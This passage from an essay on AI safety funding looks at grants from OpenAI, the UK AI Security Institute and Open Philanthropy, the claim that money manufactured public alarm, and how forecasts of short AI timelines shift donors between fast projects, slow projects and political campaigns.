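OpenAI said that no single organisation could ensure that very capable AI was safe, and that it wanted to support ideas that people could pursue outside the leading laboratories. This is a reasonable case for the grant, and it includes no deadline. OpenAI already employed safety researchers, so it did not need a public campaign to make it aware of the subject, though it may have valued the goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute likewise justifies the fund by the seriousness of the danger, saying that without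 progress on alignment, people may be unable to understand or control future systems.

Coefficient Giving's reasons for funding AI safety research have changed less than the amounts it spends. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, wrote that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and gave this as one reason to make AI risk a priority. This modest forecast was enough because the stakes seemed enormous and almost nobody else was funding the work. In February 2025 the foundation invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them, roughly 34 times what it had added to the 2015 grants.

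Raising the money meant convincing two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the staff who advise them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Moskovitz and another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies". Relying on a few insiders lets the field raise money quickly but puts its funding at risk if one of them changes course.

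Total spending in 2025 and 2026 is hard to calculate because the available figures can't be reliably added together. Companies do not report their own safety research in a comparable way, donors often count training and policy work, and adding the Alignment Project to its backers' budgets could count some money twice. The British institute's £66 million (about $89 million) and Open Philanthropy's $40 million call come to nearly $130 million planned for 2025 or the financial year that began in 2025, which is a minimum for spending outside the companies. For 2026, the known amounts include the institute's £60 million and whatever part of the extra £120 million it spends before April.

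### Did the money create the alarm?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that money was creating the urgency. He accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

He was right that donors had paid for warnings. But the comparison doesn't show that the warnings caused the gap, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including recent economic growth and what newspapers may print. The gap also predates ChatGPT and both of the 2023 warnings. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese and 35% of American respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, a gap of 43 points, compared with 44 in Sacks's figures.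 Donors had been funding work on AI risk for years by then, but little of it had reached the general public.

### Whether people want to pay for it

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether the public wants to fund AI safety research. Many polls cover AI, but their topics are worry, regulation, pauses and bans. None of the urgency experiments described so far measured support for safety research separately. Menon and Zhang, like Bingaman's group, asked only about AI research in general.

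The answer matters more to a minister than to a donor, because a minister may have to defend the spending. Advocates of AI safety research can't use public support to resist cuts like those made to nanotechnology safety research if nobody has measured it.

A pollster would learn little by asking "Should the government fund research to make AI safer?" Nearly everyone would probably agree, since the question mentions no cost and few people are against safety. It would be more useful to say that the AI Security Institute's planned £60 million is about 87 pence a year for each person in Britain, and then ask whether the government should spend more, less or the same. The pollster could also tell a second group what £60 million would buy in the health service before they answer. If half of each group first read that dangerous AI might arrive within three years, the pollster would find out whether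 urgency raises support for spending, and whether it still does when people are reminded what else the money could buy.

### How short timelines change what donors buy

A donor who comes to believe that transformative AI is near may not give more. She may give sooner, or to different projects.

Suppose she can fund either a two-year project to improve tests for deception in AI systems, or a seven-year one to train researchers and develop a new method of control. They cost the same, and she assumes that results are worthless if they come after transformative AI. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it arrives before the short project ends and a 50% chance that it arrives before the long one does. The short project then has a 75% chance of being in time and the long one 50%. For the long project to be the better choice, its results must be worth more than

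0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 times as much.

She then reads an alarming forecast and raises her two estimates to 60% and 80%. The chances of being in time fall to 40% and 20%, and the long project must now be worth more than

0.40 / 0.20 = 2 times as much.

If she had expected it to be worth 1.7 times as much, the forecast has changed her decision.

The ratio depends on the chance that AI will not arrive before the long project ends in year seven, given that it has not arrived by the end of year two. The forecast lowered that chance from two in three to one in two. News that made AI more likely to arrive in the next two years, but did not affect that chance, would not change her choice between the two projects.

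But both projects are now worse uses of her money. The short one's chance of being useful has fallen from 75% to 40%. She might spend her money faster, since savings intended for year three now have only a 40% chance of being useful. Or she might decide that research can no longer succeed in time and instead fund attempts to slow AI development. MIRI made a similar change when it moved from technical work to campaigning for a halt. Urgency can therefore bring new donors to the cause while leading some existing ones to stop funding research.

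Donors can also favour one length of project by accident. Open Philanthropy notes that Musk's 2015 gift had to be paid out evenly over three years, which made it hard to spend it all if any one- or two-year projects won. Open Philanthropy's own grant and requests to some applicants to spread their work over a longer period solved the problem.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

The hypothetical donor compares two projects using one set of odds, but real forecasters disagree widely, and many are individually unsure. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a wide forecast in 2026 for when AI will match top experts at almost every mental task. The middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A donor who reduces that range to "about 2030" will neglect both the work that would matter if such AI arrives earlier and the work that would matter if it arrives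 later.

Some slow projects can achieve things that fast ones cannot. A doctoral student needs years of training and may then train others. A new research field can grow from a few people to several hundred. If such a project takes five years and has a one-in-five chance of being too late, that risk lowers its expected value by only a fifth, and the best slow project may still be worth more than the best fast one. A slow project should also not depend too heavily on today's leading companies, technology or government, because all of these may be different in ten years.

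The 2015 grants offer some support for this. Paul Christiano, who led one of the winning projects on how AI might learn what people value, later co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI from human judgements. OpenAI used a later version of that method to train ChatGPT, which was released seven years after the grants. Christiano might have done the same work without the money, but a donor in 2015 who insisted on results within two years would have had little reason to fund that kind of research.

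Those who prefer fast projects have a good reply. If transformative AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on its dangers, so each useful result may matter more. Fast work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while slow work is no help if it comes early. The same example shows how much this can matter. With the donor's original odds, there is a 25% chance that AI arrives after the short project ends but before the long one does. If results count double in that case, the short project scores

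0.25 × 2 + 0.50 = 1.0,

while the long one still scores 0.50. The long project must again be worth twice as much, although nobody has changed a forecast.

This is a reason to put extra money into fast work, but not to put all of it there. One donor need not fund work for every possible timeline if others fund the rest. That fails if most donors respond to the same alarming forecast at once and move their money in the same direction, which is easy to imagine in a field with so few donors.

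### Money for politics

Some of the money that alarm attracts goes to elections. Leading the Future, an industry-backed American political group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state laws that its backers think would slow AI development. Public First Action, on the other side, supports candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million.

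The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that industry-backed groups accuse AI safety advocates of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Sacks has since started his own political group.

These sums are large for a field this small. Leading the Future's opening commitments exceeded the British institute's budget for a year, and Anthropic's gift was more than two and a half times OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. But political spending doesn't necessarily reduce research funding. Leading the Future's backers would be unlikely to have spent their money on safety grants. American charities cannot legally support candidates, so a foundation cannot simply move its research budget into an election. Companies and rich individuals spending their own money can fund either, so politics and research do compete for their money.

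A donor could defend funding a political campaign instead of research because a government can spend far more than she can. Suppose $10 million would pay for either about 50 research grants of the size made in 2015 or a campaign to create a $200 million public research programme. If public and private research money are equally well spent, the campaign is the better choice when it raises the chance of the programme being created by more than 5 percentage points. That might be achievable for a law that few people oppose.

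The 2026 midterms give little reason to think that campaign spending will bring money to safety research, because the rival groups' advertisements mostly avoided AI, and a candidate who wins on healthcare has no mandate to fund such research. Leading the Future can also cancel the effect of another $10 million from Public First Action by spending the same amount, but it cannot undo a finished research project. Donors who believe that only a few years remain may still choose politics, since a law that slows development would give every other project more time. Those who mainly want more research have a stronger case for paying for it directly or asking a minister specifically to fund it.
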